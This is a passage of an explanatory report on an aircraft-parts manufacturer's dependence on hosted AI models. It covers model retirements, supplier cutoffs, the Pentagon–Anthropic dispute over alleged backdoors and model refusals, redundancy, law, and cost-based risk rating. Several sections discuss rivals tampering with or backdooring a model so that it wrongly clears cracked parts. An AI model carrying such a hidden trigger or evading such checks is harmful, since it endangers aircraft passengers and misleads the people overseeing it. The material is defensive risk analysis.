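Most withdrawals happen because suppliers replace old models with newer ones, and have nothing to do with rivalry. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 11 June that it would shut down these and several related models, including their dated versions, six months later. Customers' fine-tuned versions would stop working on the same day. If the manufacturer had fine-tuned GPT-5 on its old inspection reports, it would have had six months to fine-tune another model and test it from the beginning.

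After such a shutdown, a request for the old model returns an error message. Google, however, planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Redirection is convenient for a chatbot, but an error is safer for the manufacturer because its software can hold a part when no verdict arrives. A redirected request would return a normal-looking verdict from a model that the engineers have never tested.

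The replacement may also cost more or need different settings. OpenAI's suggested substitute for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input and does not support the "minimal" reasoning setting that GPT-5 supported.

### Windsurf and Cursor

In June 2025, after news reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity that it sold directly to Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that his company had received less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and preferred to keep it for lasting customers. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and Windsurf regained access to Claude in July under a different owner.

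Cursor, another coding tool, faced a similar cutoff after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying it with models, with 12 November as the proposed last day. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought it, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that the admission concerned distillation.

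Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) also quotes his estimate that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's traffic. OpenAI also had a commercial interest, since it sells a rival coding agent, Codex, which it recommended to Cursor's users as one alternative. Musk's admission supports OpenAI's stated reason, but an outsider can't tell how much the rivalry contributed to its decision.

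The cutoff never took effect. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The agreement adds protections on how customers may use OpenAI's models and their output, and gives the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, access to OpenAI's newest models. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (The Standard, 2026).

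OpenAI's contract with Cursor had a change-of-control clause, which gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a sale. OpenAI says it gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days. During that time Cursor could keep the existing models but would get no new ones. Its users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that this would not have restored autocomplete, background agents or several other features. Cursor could wait for a settlement because it already offered other suppliers' models, and one of those suppliers, Anthropic, promised to add capacity for it.

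The manufacturer does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, but such a dispute could still affect it. If it bought its inspection tool from a small software firm, and a competitor of the model's developer acquired that firm, the developer might give notice of a change or withdrawal only to the software firm. The manufacturer should therefore require the software firm to pass on any notice within a day or two.

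### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American military has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security users, since March 2025. The contract prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. The Pentagon held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military decisions.

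On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a court filing in which the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought somebody was crossing its red lines. In an internal memorandum, the Pentagon also called the model a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

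Anthropic submitted sworn evidence that it could do nothing to a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the main points, which the government did not rebut:

- Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and cannot afterwards access, alter or shut it down.
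- A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, somebody has to replace it with a newly trained model.
- The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluation.
- Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor in Claude Gov scores them for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

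Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions on the Pentagon. In its ordinary commercial service, Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity it considers harmful and sometimes intervene.

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. Under section 3252 of the military code, a supply chain risk is the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system to spy on it or disrupt or degrade its use. On 27 August the court in California ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. It noted that the government had backed away from its claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. It cited an email that a senior Pentagon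 official sent Anthropic the day after the formal designation, saying that a contract was "very close".

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a broader definition, which covers "any person" and not only an adversary. Its list of dangers adds data extraction, and ends with "otherwise manipulate" where section 3252 has "otherwise subvert". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under this law by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered only what the company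 does to its product.

The courts also viewed some of the evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority in Washington relied on two episodes, one in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency and one in which Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The California court discussed what appear to be the same episodes. It found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem. It also found that, before the designation, Anthropic had told the Pentagon it did not object to the operation.

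Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it do. Otherwise, she argued, the government could exclude any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction it dislikes. The National Law Review's lawyers think a supplier might now count as a risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying, or merely push a software update.

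The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 act remains in force, although the California court set aside the designation under section 3252. The exclusion applies only to the Pentagon and its contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

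### Who can push an update?

The Pentagon's claim covered interference both before and during an operation. Anthropic's evidence answers the claim about interference during an operation, because if nobody at the company can reach the deployed copy, nobody there can disable it in the middle of a battle. The evidence is less conclusive about interference beforehand, because Anthropic trains every new model and decides what it will refuse. The Pentagon can test a model before accepting it, but tests can miss a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know. A buyer would have the same difficulty with any other developer's model.

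Customers can therefore compare services by asking who is able to change the model and who has to agree first.

| Arrangement | Who can change the model | Who has to approve | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary endpoint | The supplier, at any time | Nobody outside the supplier | Change, limit or end the service |
| Endpoint with a fixed version | The supplier, which promises not to | The customer, until the version retires | Change the filters and software around the model; retire it |
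| Separate copy on another company's machines, as with Claude Gov | Whoever runs the machines | The customer, after testing | Build limits into the next model, or refuse to supply one |
| Open model on the customer's own machines | The customer | The customer | Nothing to that copy |

The third arrangement protects the customer from the developer but not from the operator of the machines, who could install a different model. Attestation would help against such a substitution if the enclave's software also measures the weights.

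The manufacturer would probably use an endpoint with a fixed model version, since few developers would set up a separate copy for one factory. It should then ask which of the supplier's employees can change the filters, standing instructions or software that its requests pass through, and whether one person can do so alone. The supplier should require a second employee to approve each change and keep a record that neither can edit. Bribing one employee would then be less useful, because a rival would have to recruit two.

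Requiring the customer's approval can also cause harm by delaying urgent repairs. If the supplier found a serious security flaw on a Friday evening, waiting for a factory manager's signature would leave it open all weekend. The contract can let the supplier make such repairs without approval, provided it tells the manufacturer the same day what it changed. The manufacturer would then hold doubtful parts until it had run its reserve set of inspection reports.

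### When a drone hits the data centre

In March 2026 Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike nearby had damaged one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and interrupted power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

Cloud operators divide each region into zones, whose data centres have separate power and are far enough apart that a fire or flood should not disable two of them. Many customers keep a copy in a second zone, which protects against accidents, but an attacker can target several zones. The manufacturer would need a copy in another region to survive such an attack. It should check in advance that its model is available there and that export rules allow it to send reports on military parts to the country where that region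 is located.

### What to put in the contract

Before it negotiates, the manufacturer should calculate how much notice it needs. Suppose it takes two weeks to choose another model, two to adapt the software, three for acceptance tests, four to run the old and new models side by side, and three to get approval from its own customers. The total is 14 weeks, or 98 days. OpenAI's usual six months' notice would be enough. Cursor's 76 days would leave the manufacturer without a tested model for about three weeks, and Windsurf's five days would leave it without one for about three months.

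With that figure in hand, it can ask for these terms:

- **A fixed version.** The contract should name the exact model and cover the number of bits per weight, the standing instructions, the filters and the settings as well. A dated model name is not enough, because the configuration behind it can still change.

- **Notice and overlap.** The supplier should give at least 98 days' notice of a retirement or a planned change, and keep the old version running during that time. It should return an error after the last day and never redirect requests to another model.

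- **Approval of updates.** The manufacturer should decide when to move its own requests to the new version, after running its private inspection reports on both. Urgent security repairs are the exception.

- **Audit rights.** The supplier should give the manufacturer, or an auditor they both accept, a record of every change that affected its requests. The auditor should be able to compare the hash of the running model with the one in the contract. A general security certificate shows that the supplier follows certain procedures, but seldom which model answered on a particular Tuesday.

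- **Suspension.** The supplier should give its reasons and allow time to correct a breach, unless the law or an immediate danger requires it to act at once. It should continue the service during a dispute over a bill.

- **Changes of ownership.** OpenAI's clause let the supplier leave when its customer changed hands. The manufacturer needs the reverse as well: prompt news if somebody buys the supplier, and the right to leave without a penalty if the buyer is a competitor.

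- **Return of data.** The manufacturer should get back its fine-tuning data, logs and settings in a form that another supplier can use. It should not expect to receive a fine-tuned version of a closed model.

A customer that spends a few thousand dollars a month will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. It can still look for a seller whose published terms are close to what it wants, or ask its software firm to negotiate on behalf of several factories. If it can't get a term it considers essential, it needs a fallback that makes the term less important. It needs a fallback even if it gets the term, because a contract gives it a claim for compensation after the supplier has stopped, often up to a modest limit, and the factory must keep checking parts in the meantime.

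### Why two suppliers may fail together

A second supplier seems to solve the problem, but both may depend on the same cloud. Suppose each supplier is out of service 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for:

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or about 13 minutes a year

Now suppose that both rent machines from one cloud company, and that failures of that cloud cause 0.2 of the 0.5 percentage points. Whenever the cloud fails, both suppliers fail. Their combined outage becomes:

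0.002 + 0.003 × 0.003 ≈ 0.002, or nearly 18 hours a year

The second supplier still reduces downtime by more than half, but the manufacturer has about 80 times as much downtime as in the first calculation. Even separate clouds are not fully independent, because when one large supplier fails, its customers all turn to the others, which may run short of capacity.

Other shared dependencies are easy to overlook. Both suppliers might sell the same developer's model, so a decision by that developer could make both services unavailable. The manufacturer might reach both suppliers through one router, or keep the access keys for both on one platform, as a customer of Railway might have done. It should trace each route as far as the data centre and ask both suppliers which cloud companies they use.

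| What goes wrong | Same model from another cloud | Different model on the same cloud | Different model on another cloud | Open model in the factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main cloud fails | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| The developer withdraws the model | Usually fails | Works | Works | Works |
| A government bars the developer | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| A router that both services use fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
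| The factory loses its internet connection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |

Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a model that Anthropic has stopped serving might remain available from one of them for some time. This is an exception to the first column.

### Keeping the fallback ready

In 2026, American agencies began preparing only after Trump gave his order on a Friday. The following Monday, the Department of Health and Human Services told its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of that week. The Pentagon, which used them in more important systems, gave itself 180 days to do so.

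The manufacturer can avoid this by putting its second model through the same acceptance procedure as the first, then sending it a small share of the real reports every day, perhaps 5%. Only the main model's verdict would count. The daily use shows that the account, keys and software for the second model still work. Engineers can also watch for a sudden rise in disagreements between the two models, which is a sign that one of them may have changed.

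Twice a year the manufacturer should disconnect the main supplier for a full working day and run on the second one. A ten-minute trial would not reveal that the second supplier limits how many requests a customer can send per hour.

A fallback also gives an attacker another way in. If the second model has weaker protection, a rival could tamper with it and then disable the first, so that the factory switches over automatically. A person should approve any switch that lasts longer than an hour or so. Before approving it, they should run a few dozen reports with known answers through the second model, since the parts can wait for this check.

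A backup open model on the factory's own machines keeps working during every event in the table, and no supplier can retire it. It may be less capable than the hosted model, but engineers can compensate by setting it to flag any doubtful part. Suppose this reduces the share of cracked parts it misses from 5% to 2%. It might also send twice as many sound parts for a second check, which the inspectors could manage for a week but not for a year.

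If every model fails, people have to take over. Suppose the factory produces 400 reports a day, of which the model normally sends 60 for a second check, and the inspectors have time for only 80. Ordinary software can pick out the parts whose reports record a measured crack, and the engineers can add those that matter most to the safety of the aircraft. If this yields 70 parts, the inspectors check those first. The other 330 wait, because the software would miss a crack that the first inspector described only in words.

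After three days about 1,000 parts would be waiting, and someone in sales would propose shipping them. The written procedure should specify who may release a part without a second decision, and exclude anyone whose bonus depends on deliveries. The inspectors also need practice, because if the model has sorted the reports for two years, newer staff may never have done it themselves. The factory should have the inspectors sort one day's reports by hand every few months.

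### What the law requires

Few laws protect an ordinary manufacturer from losing its AI supplier. The strictest rules apply to finance.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties that bear on hosted AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in application since 17 January 2025 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms; also technology suppliers that EU authorities designate as critical | Contract terms, audit rights, tested exit plans, checks for dependence on one supplier |
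| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against poisoned data |
| UK regime for critical third parties, with rules in force since 1 January 2025 | Suppliers to the financial sector that the Treasury designates | Risk management, testing and reporting of serious incidents |
| US defence act for 2026, section 1513 | The Pentagon first; its AI contractors once the rules enter their contracts | A security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys |

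DORA comes closest to requiring the contract described above. A financial firm's agreement with a technology supplier must state the service levels, where the supplier processes data, and the rights and notice periods for ending the contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, the agreement must also give the firm rights of access, inspection and audit, and a transition period when the contract ends. Before signing, the firm must consider whether it could replace the supplier, and whether it would depend too heavily on one company or on closely connected ones. DORA does not give the customer a general right to approve each new version of a model. A manufacturer outside finance can still copy these terms, and a supplier that serves banks in Europe will already know them.

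Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems resilient against attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust. The wording about outsiders does not fit a supplier that changes its own model, though other parts of the Act require a new assessment after a substantial modification. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The manufacturer's inspection model may never come under Article 15, because the Act leaves most of aviation to separate rules and an internal inspection aid does not obviously match any listed use. A lawyer should confirm this before the firm relies on it.

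Even if a cloud company serves half the UK's banks, it has no duties under the country's critical third parties regime until the Treasury designates it. After designation, the banks are still responsible for their own arrangements. The regime would help the manufacturer only indirectly, if it led a cloud company to run its data centres better for all its customers.

Section 1513 covers dangers such as poisoned data, tampering and theft. It directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI and add them to its procurement rules, so a contractor's duties depend on its contract.

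A manufacturer that sells to the Pentagon already has a more immediate duty, because a standard clause in federal contracts bars contractors from providing or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review's lawyers think it is unclear whether this covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and supports the contract only indirectly. A model that reads inspection reports on military brackets is much more closely tied to the contract work. Contractors have also been asked to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products, so the manufacturer would need to know whether any of its software, including software bought from others, contains Claude. If the inspection model were Claude, the manufacturer would have to replace it on military work even though neither company wanted to end the service.

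## Rating the risk and deciding whether to deploy

The law seldom specifies how much protection a manufacturer's AI needs, or whether the manufacturer should use a hosted model at all. The aircraft-parts maker could adopt every safeguard described so far, but each one takes money or inspectors' time. To choose among them, it needs some idea of how much harm sabotage would do and how likely it is, though many organisations estimate only the harm.

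### How agencies and firms assess the risk

In October 2023 the American president gave federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, then compared them with six basic steps drawn from federal guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that all 17 identified uses of AI and 16 listed ways to reduce the risks. Only one gave the likelihood of a threat succeeding, and none measured both the size of the harm and its probability. None fully matched its safeguards to its risks, partly because the agencies had not worked out how large each risk was.

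The agencies blamed the deadline and a lack of data on AI's uses and risks. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had also not asked for probabilities in its instructions. DHS improved its template in August 2024 and promised to fill the remaining gaps by the end of March 2025. It then paused related work while the government reviewed its infrastructure policy. As of February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027.

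GAO is right that an agency can't rank risks by harm alone, but a better template won't provide the data needed to estimate how likely each risk is. An official who had to enter a probability for the sabotage of hosted AI would be guessing, and readers might mistake the guess for a measurement.

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations said they assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all the organisations, 40% do so periodically and 24% only once. The survey had 804 respondents from 92 countries, including executives, academics and public-sector security leaders, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. They were describing their own organisations, and people who answer such surveys probably take security more seriously than most. An "assessment" might also be only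 a questionnaire for the supplier, which would not reveal later changes to the hosted model.

In the survey, two thirds of organisations evaluate their suppliers' security, but only 33% comprehensively map their supply chains and 27% simulate incidents or practise recovery. A firm that evaluates its suppliers but doesn't map its supply chain may know its software vendor well and still be unaware of the router or data centre behind it. Among organisations with industrial equipment, only 16% report security issues with that equipment to their boards, so the people who approve an AI project may not know about those issues.

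### Guidance for industrial control systems

The strictest official advice concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines and dams. In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partners published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, because they can be unreliable and invent plausible answers.

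The agencies want operators to ask first whether an established method would do the job. An operator that still chooses AI should know how often the system misses faults and raises false alarms, and set limits at which the process returns to ordinary automation or manual control. It should also ask whether the product can run on site or without constant access to the supplier's cloud. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

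The manufacturer's inspection model reads reports and doesn't control a machine, so this advice may not formally cover it. But deciding that a bracket needs no second check is a safety decision in the ordinary sense, and a language model can be just as unreliable when it reads reports as when it controls a machine.

The agencies give little help with weighing the risk. Their worked example is an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and is meant to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. They name the risk of replacing equipment too early but not the risk that the AI misses a failure, and they give no probability for either, which is much the same gap that GAO found.

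NIST is preparing further guidance. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a plan for AI in critical infrastructure that would address fail-safe operation and deterministic behaviour. A deterministic system gives identical answers to identical inputs, which ordinary hosted language models seldom guarantee.

### What two months of sabotage would cost

Suppose the manufacturer's bracket line produces 40,000 inspection reports a year, and 200 of the brackets are defective. The model normally sends 95% of the defective ones, or 190, for a second check, and the other ten leave the factory. For simplicity, assume the second check finds every defect and defects occur evenly throughout the year.

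A rival then interferes with the model and halves its catch rate to 47.5%. The number of extra defective parts that leave the factory is:

200 × (0.95 − 0.475) × days until discovery ÷ 365

If nobody tests the model, the manufacturer may first learn of the sabotage from a customer's complaint. If that takes 60 days, about 15.6 extra defective parts will have left the factory. At an average cost to the manufacturer of $250,000 each, the total is about $3.9 million. If the manufacturer discovers the sabotage after seven days, about 1.8 extra defective parts will have left, and the total is about $0.46 million.

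Seven days is a reasonable estimate for weekly testing. With about 50 private test reports on defective parts each week, an unchanged model would wrongly clear two or three and the sabotaged one about 26, a difference the engineers would be very unlikely to miss. If finished brackets usually spend a few days in the warehouse, the engineers might also recover some of the 1.8 parts before they reached customers.

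### Why a colour-coded matrix can mislead

Many firms would rate this risk with a matrix. An assessor picks a band for likelihood and another for harm, multiplies their numbers, and reads off a colour. A simple version might look like this:

| | Harm $0.1–1 million (2) | Harm $1–10 million (3) | Harm above $10 million (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% a year (1) | 2, green | 3, green | 4, amber |
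| 1–10% a year (2) | 4, amber | 6, amber | 8, red |
| Above 10% a year (3) | 6, amber | 9, red | 12, red |

If the 60-day sabotage has a yearly probability of 0.9%, it scores 3 and is green. A computer fault that costs $150,000 and has a yearly probability of 1.1% scores 4 and is amber. But the average yearly loss from the sabotage is $35,100, about 21 times the $1,650 from the fault. A manager who paid for safeguards against amber risks before green ones would deal with the smaller risk first.

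The bands are also so wide that very different risks can get the same rating. The sabotage would still be rated green at a probability of 0.01%, when the average loss is only $390 a year.

Splitting a risk can also make it look smaller. The manufacturer's earlier list had seven kinds of party that could interfere. If each had an independent 0.9% chance of causing this loss, an assessor rating them separately would mark all seven green, even though the chance that at least one causes the loss is 6.1%, which is amber.

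Narrower bands would reduce these errors but not remove them. A matrix is still useful for sorting a long list in an afternoon, especially when engineers and sales staff discuss it together. NIST also uses a ranking in its draft, which assigns security goals priorities from 1 to 3, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. Such a ranking can help a firm decide what to examine first, but not how much to spend.

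### When weekly testing pays for itself

An expected-loss calculation, which multiplies the cost of an event by its probability, can show whether a safeguard is worth its price. But nobody knows how likely sabotage of the manufacturer's model is. The manufacturer can instead calculate how likely sabotage would have to be for the safeguard to pay for itself.

Suppose weekly testing costs $20,000 a year and reduces the time to discovery from 60 days to seven. It pays for itself if the yearly probability of such sabotage is higher than:

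$20,000 ÷ ($3.90 million − $0.46 million) ≈ 0.6%

That is about once in 170 years. A manager may not know whether the true figure is 0.1% or 3%, but can see what a mistake would cost in either case. At 0.1%, testing saves an average of $3,400 a year, about $16,600 less than it costs. At 3%, testing saves about $103,000 a year, so a manufacturer that doesn't test is about $83,000 worse off. Wrongly deciding not to test could therefore cost more than wrongly deciding to test.

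A guess at the probability would add little to this, because there is almost no evidence to base one on. To show with 95% confidence that a firm's yearly probability of sabotage is below 0.6%, researchers would have to follow about 500 similar firms for a year and find no cases, assuming they would notice every one. If only one case in 27 came to light, as in the earlier illustration, they would need about 13,500 firms.

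The break-even figure depends on the other assumptions, so the manufacturer should change them one at a time:

| Changed assumption | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| Each weekly test has only a 50% chance of detecting the sabotage | 0.7% |
| 5% of weekly tests raise a false alarm, and each costs $5,000 to investigate | 1.0% |
| Somebody would notice after 20 days without any testing | 2.4% |
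| A missed part costs $50,000 instead of $250,000 | 2.9% |
| The sabotage affects only a tenth of the defective parts | 5.8% |

The test does not need to be very accurate to be useful here. One that detects the problem half the time still finds it after about two weeks on average, long before a customer would. The last row is more worrying because a general test might miss a narrow attack, although such an attack does less damage per day.

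Testing also catches accidental failures. A faulty update could halve the catch rate just as a rival could, and the defective brackets would cost the same. The manufacturer should therefore compare 0.6% with the probability of such a failure from any cause, which must be higher than the probability of sabotage alone.

### Where the average misleads

The figure of $250,000 per missed part is an average, and it may hide a crash. Suppose one missed bracket in 5,000 causes a crash that costs $1 billion, while the others cost about $50,000 each in returns and repairs. The average is then:

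$1 billion ÷ 5,000 + $50,000 = $250,000

Four fifths of this average comes from an event that the manufacturer has probably never experienced. If the event's true rate is one in 1,000, the average rises to $1.05 million, and the manufacturer could not detect the difference from any number of ordinary returns.

The expected loss from the 60-day sabotage is $3.9 million, but the manufacturer would almost never lose that amount. It would usually lose about $0.8 million, with a roughly one in 320 chance of a fatal crash that costs a billion dollars and bankrupts the company, which is worth only $200 million. If the manufacturer counts only what it could lose itself, the average cost of a missed part falls from $250,000 to $90,000, because the lower figure leaves out the harm to passengers and their families that the company couldn't pay for.

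Sabotage may also be more dangerous than an equal number of accidental mistakes. Suppose an aircraft has two brackets, either of which could carry the load alone. The factory normally ships about one defective bracket in 4,000, so if defects are independent, the chance that both are defective is about one in 16 million. A saboteur might make the model approve every bracket from a batch in which one in ten is cracked. If both brackets come from that batch, the chance is one in 100. Past accidents are therefore a poor guide to the harm from each defective part that a saboteur gets through.

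### Planning for the worst case

Under a worst-case rule, the manufacturer compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the least bad. This requires neither the unknown probability nor the misleading average. The rule suits harm that nobody can undo, but it works badly if the manufacturer applies it mechanically, because a crash is possible under every option. Even without AI, inspectors get tired and miss cracks.

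Banning the model could make things worse. Suppose that before it used AI, the factory followed fixed rules and gave a bracket a second check if an inspector had doubts about it, if a crack was measured, or if it was a particularly critical type. These rules select 5,000 brackets a year and catch 160 of the 200 defective ones. If the manufacturer went back to them, it would ship 30 more defective parts every year than it does with the model. A two-month sabotage, which may never happen, would add about half as many (15.6).

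The manufacturer could instead check every bracket twice, without letting software decide which ones need a second check. If the model normally requests 6,000 second checks and each costs $100, this would add 34,000 checks, or $3.4 million a year. The extra checks would catch the ten defective parts that the model misses, which together cost $2.5 million on average. The manufacturer might accept that expense for its most critical brackets, but probably not for all of them.

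| Method | What it needs | Result for the bracket line | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-coded matrix | A band for likelihood and one for harm | Green below 1% a year, amber from 1% to 10% | Very different risks get the same colour, and small ones don't add up | Sorting a long list |
| Expected loss | A probability, or a break-even value, and a cost | Weekly testing pays above about 0.6% a year | The average can hide a disaster | Choosing safeguards against losses the firm can survive |
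| Worst-case rule | A list of what could go wrong | No answer from the model should be able to cancel a check | It ignores likelihood and can rule out useful tools | Limiting harm that nobody can undo |

The manufacturer can use the matrix to choose which risks to study, the break-even calculation to decide how much testing to buy, and the worst-case rule to decide what the model may do.

### Let the model add checks but never remove one

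The worst outcome on the bracket line is that a cracked part leaves without a second check because the model cleared it. The manufacturer can't rule out a false "clear", since other organisations handle the answer and a narrow attack may pass its tests. But it can decide what "clear" does. If the fixed rules require a second check, "clear" should not cancel it. If they don't, "check again" should add one. In short:

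second check = required by the fixed rules OR requested by the model

However badly a saboteur corrupts the model, the factory then catches at least the 160 defective parts that the fixed rules select.

Suppose the model also selects 3,000 of the 5,000 brackets that the fixed rules select. Checking the other 2,000 raises the total from the model's 6,000 to 8,000 and costs the factory another $200,000 a year. To avoid overstating the rule's benefit, assume that these extra checks find no defects that the model missed.

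| | Fixed rules alone | Model alone | Either can require a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second checks a year | 5,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost of checks | $0.5 million | $0.6 million | $0.8 million |
| Defective parts shipped in a normal year | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Extra defective parts in 60 days if sabotage halves the model's catch rate | 0 | 15.6 | At most 4.9 |
| Extra defective parts in 60 days if the model clears everything | 0 | 31.2 | 4.9 |

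Expected loss alone would not always justify this rule. Without weekly testing, the rule saves at least $2.7 million in a 60-day sabotage, so it breaks even at a yearly sabotage probability of about 7.5%. With weekly testing, it can reduce losses for only seven days, and the break-even probability rises to about 64%. A firm that considered only expected loss might reasonably adopt the testing and reject the rule.

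Those sums leave out the main reasons for adopting the rule. Suppose a rival makes the model clear every part from a production line that accounts for a tenth of the defects, and nobody notices for a year. The model alone would let through 19 extra defective parts, compared with three under the rule. Avoiding the other 16 saves $4 million on average, so the rule breaks even if the probability of this attack is 5%. The rule also limits how many defective parts could cause a crash, and the manufacturer may have badly underestimated the cost of a crash.

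However, it changes what the manufacturer can expect from AI. Compared with the fixed rules alone, the model now adds $300,000 of checks and stops 30 more defective parts a year. It saves no labour, so if the manufacturer bought it to employ fewer inspectors, that plan no longer works.

The protection also depends on keeping the fixed rules independent of the model. Ordinary software should apply them to measurements that the first inspector enters directly, because a saboteur could alter any measurement that the model extracts from the report. The manufacturer also has to avoid weakening the rules just because the model has caught everything they caught for a year. An engineer may remove a fixed check after studying the evidence, but the software must not skip one because of the model's answer on a particular part.

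A saboteur could still make the model request a check on every bracket. With 250 working days a year, inspectors would face 160 checks a day instead of the usual 32. They should then start with the 20 that the fixed rules require, and somebody should investigate the model while the other parts wait. The attack would delay deliveries and cost money, but it would not put a cracked bracket on an aircraft.

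### Choosing among four options

For each use of AI, the manufacturer should first ask whether simple software would work as well. It should then ask what harm one wrong answer could do, and whether anything outside the model would stop that harm in time. Finally, it should ask whether its own engineers can measure the model's mistakes, and whether the factory could manage without the model for as long as it would take to replace it.

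| Decision | When it makes sense | Example at the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the hosted model | A wrong answer costs little, and somebody will notice and correct it | Drafting summaries for a monthly meeting |
| Deploy it with limits | A wrong answer could do serious harm, but fixed rules or a person can contain it; the firm can test the model and has a fallback | Requesting extra checks on brackets |
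| Run an open model locally | The same limits are in place, but the firm can't accept that a supplier may alter or withdraw the model; an open model passes the same tests, and staff can secure the machines | Requesting extra checks on military brackets |
| Do not use AI | Nothing independent would stop a harmful answer in time, nobody can measure the mistakes, or simple software is good enough | Giving final approval to release a part; comparing a measured crack with its limit |

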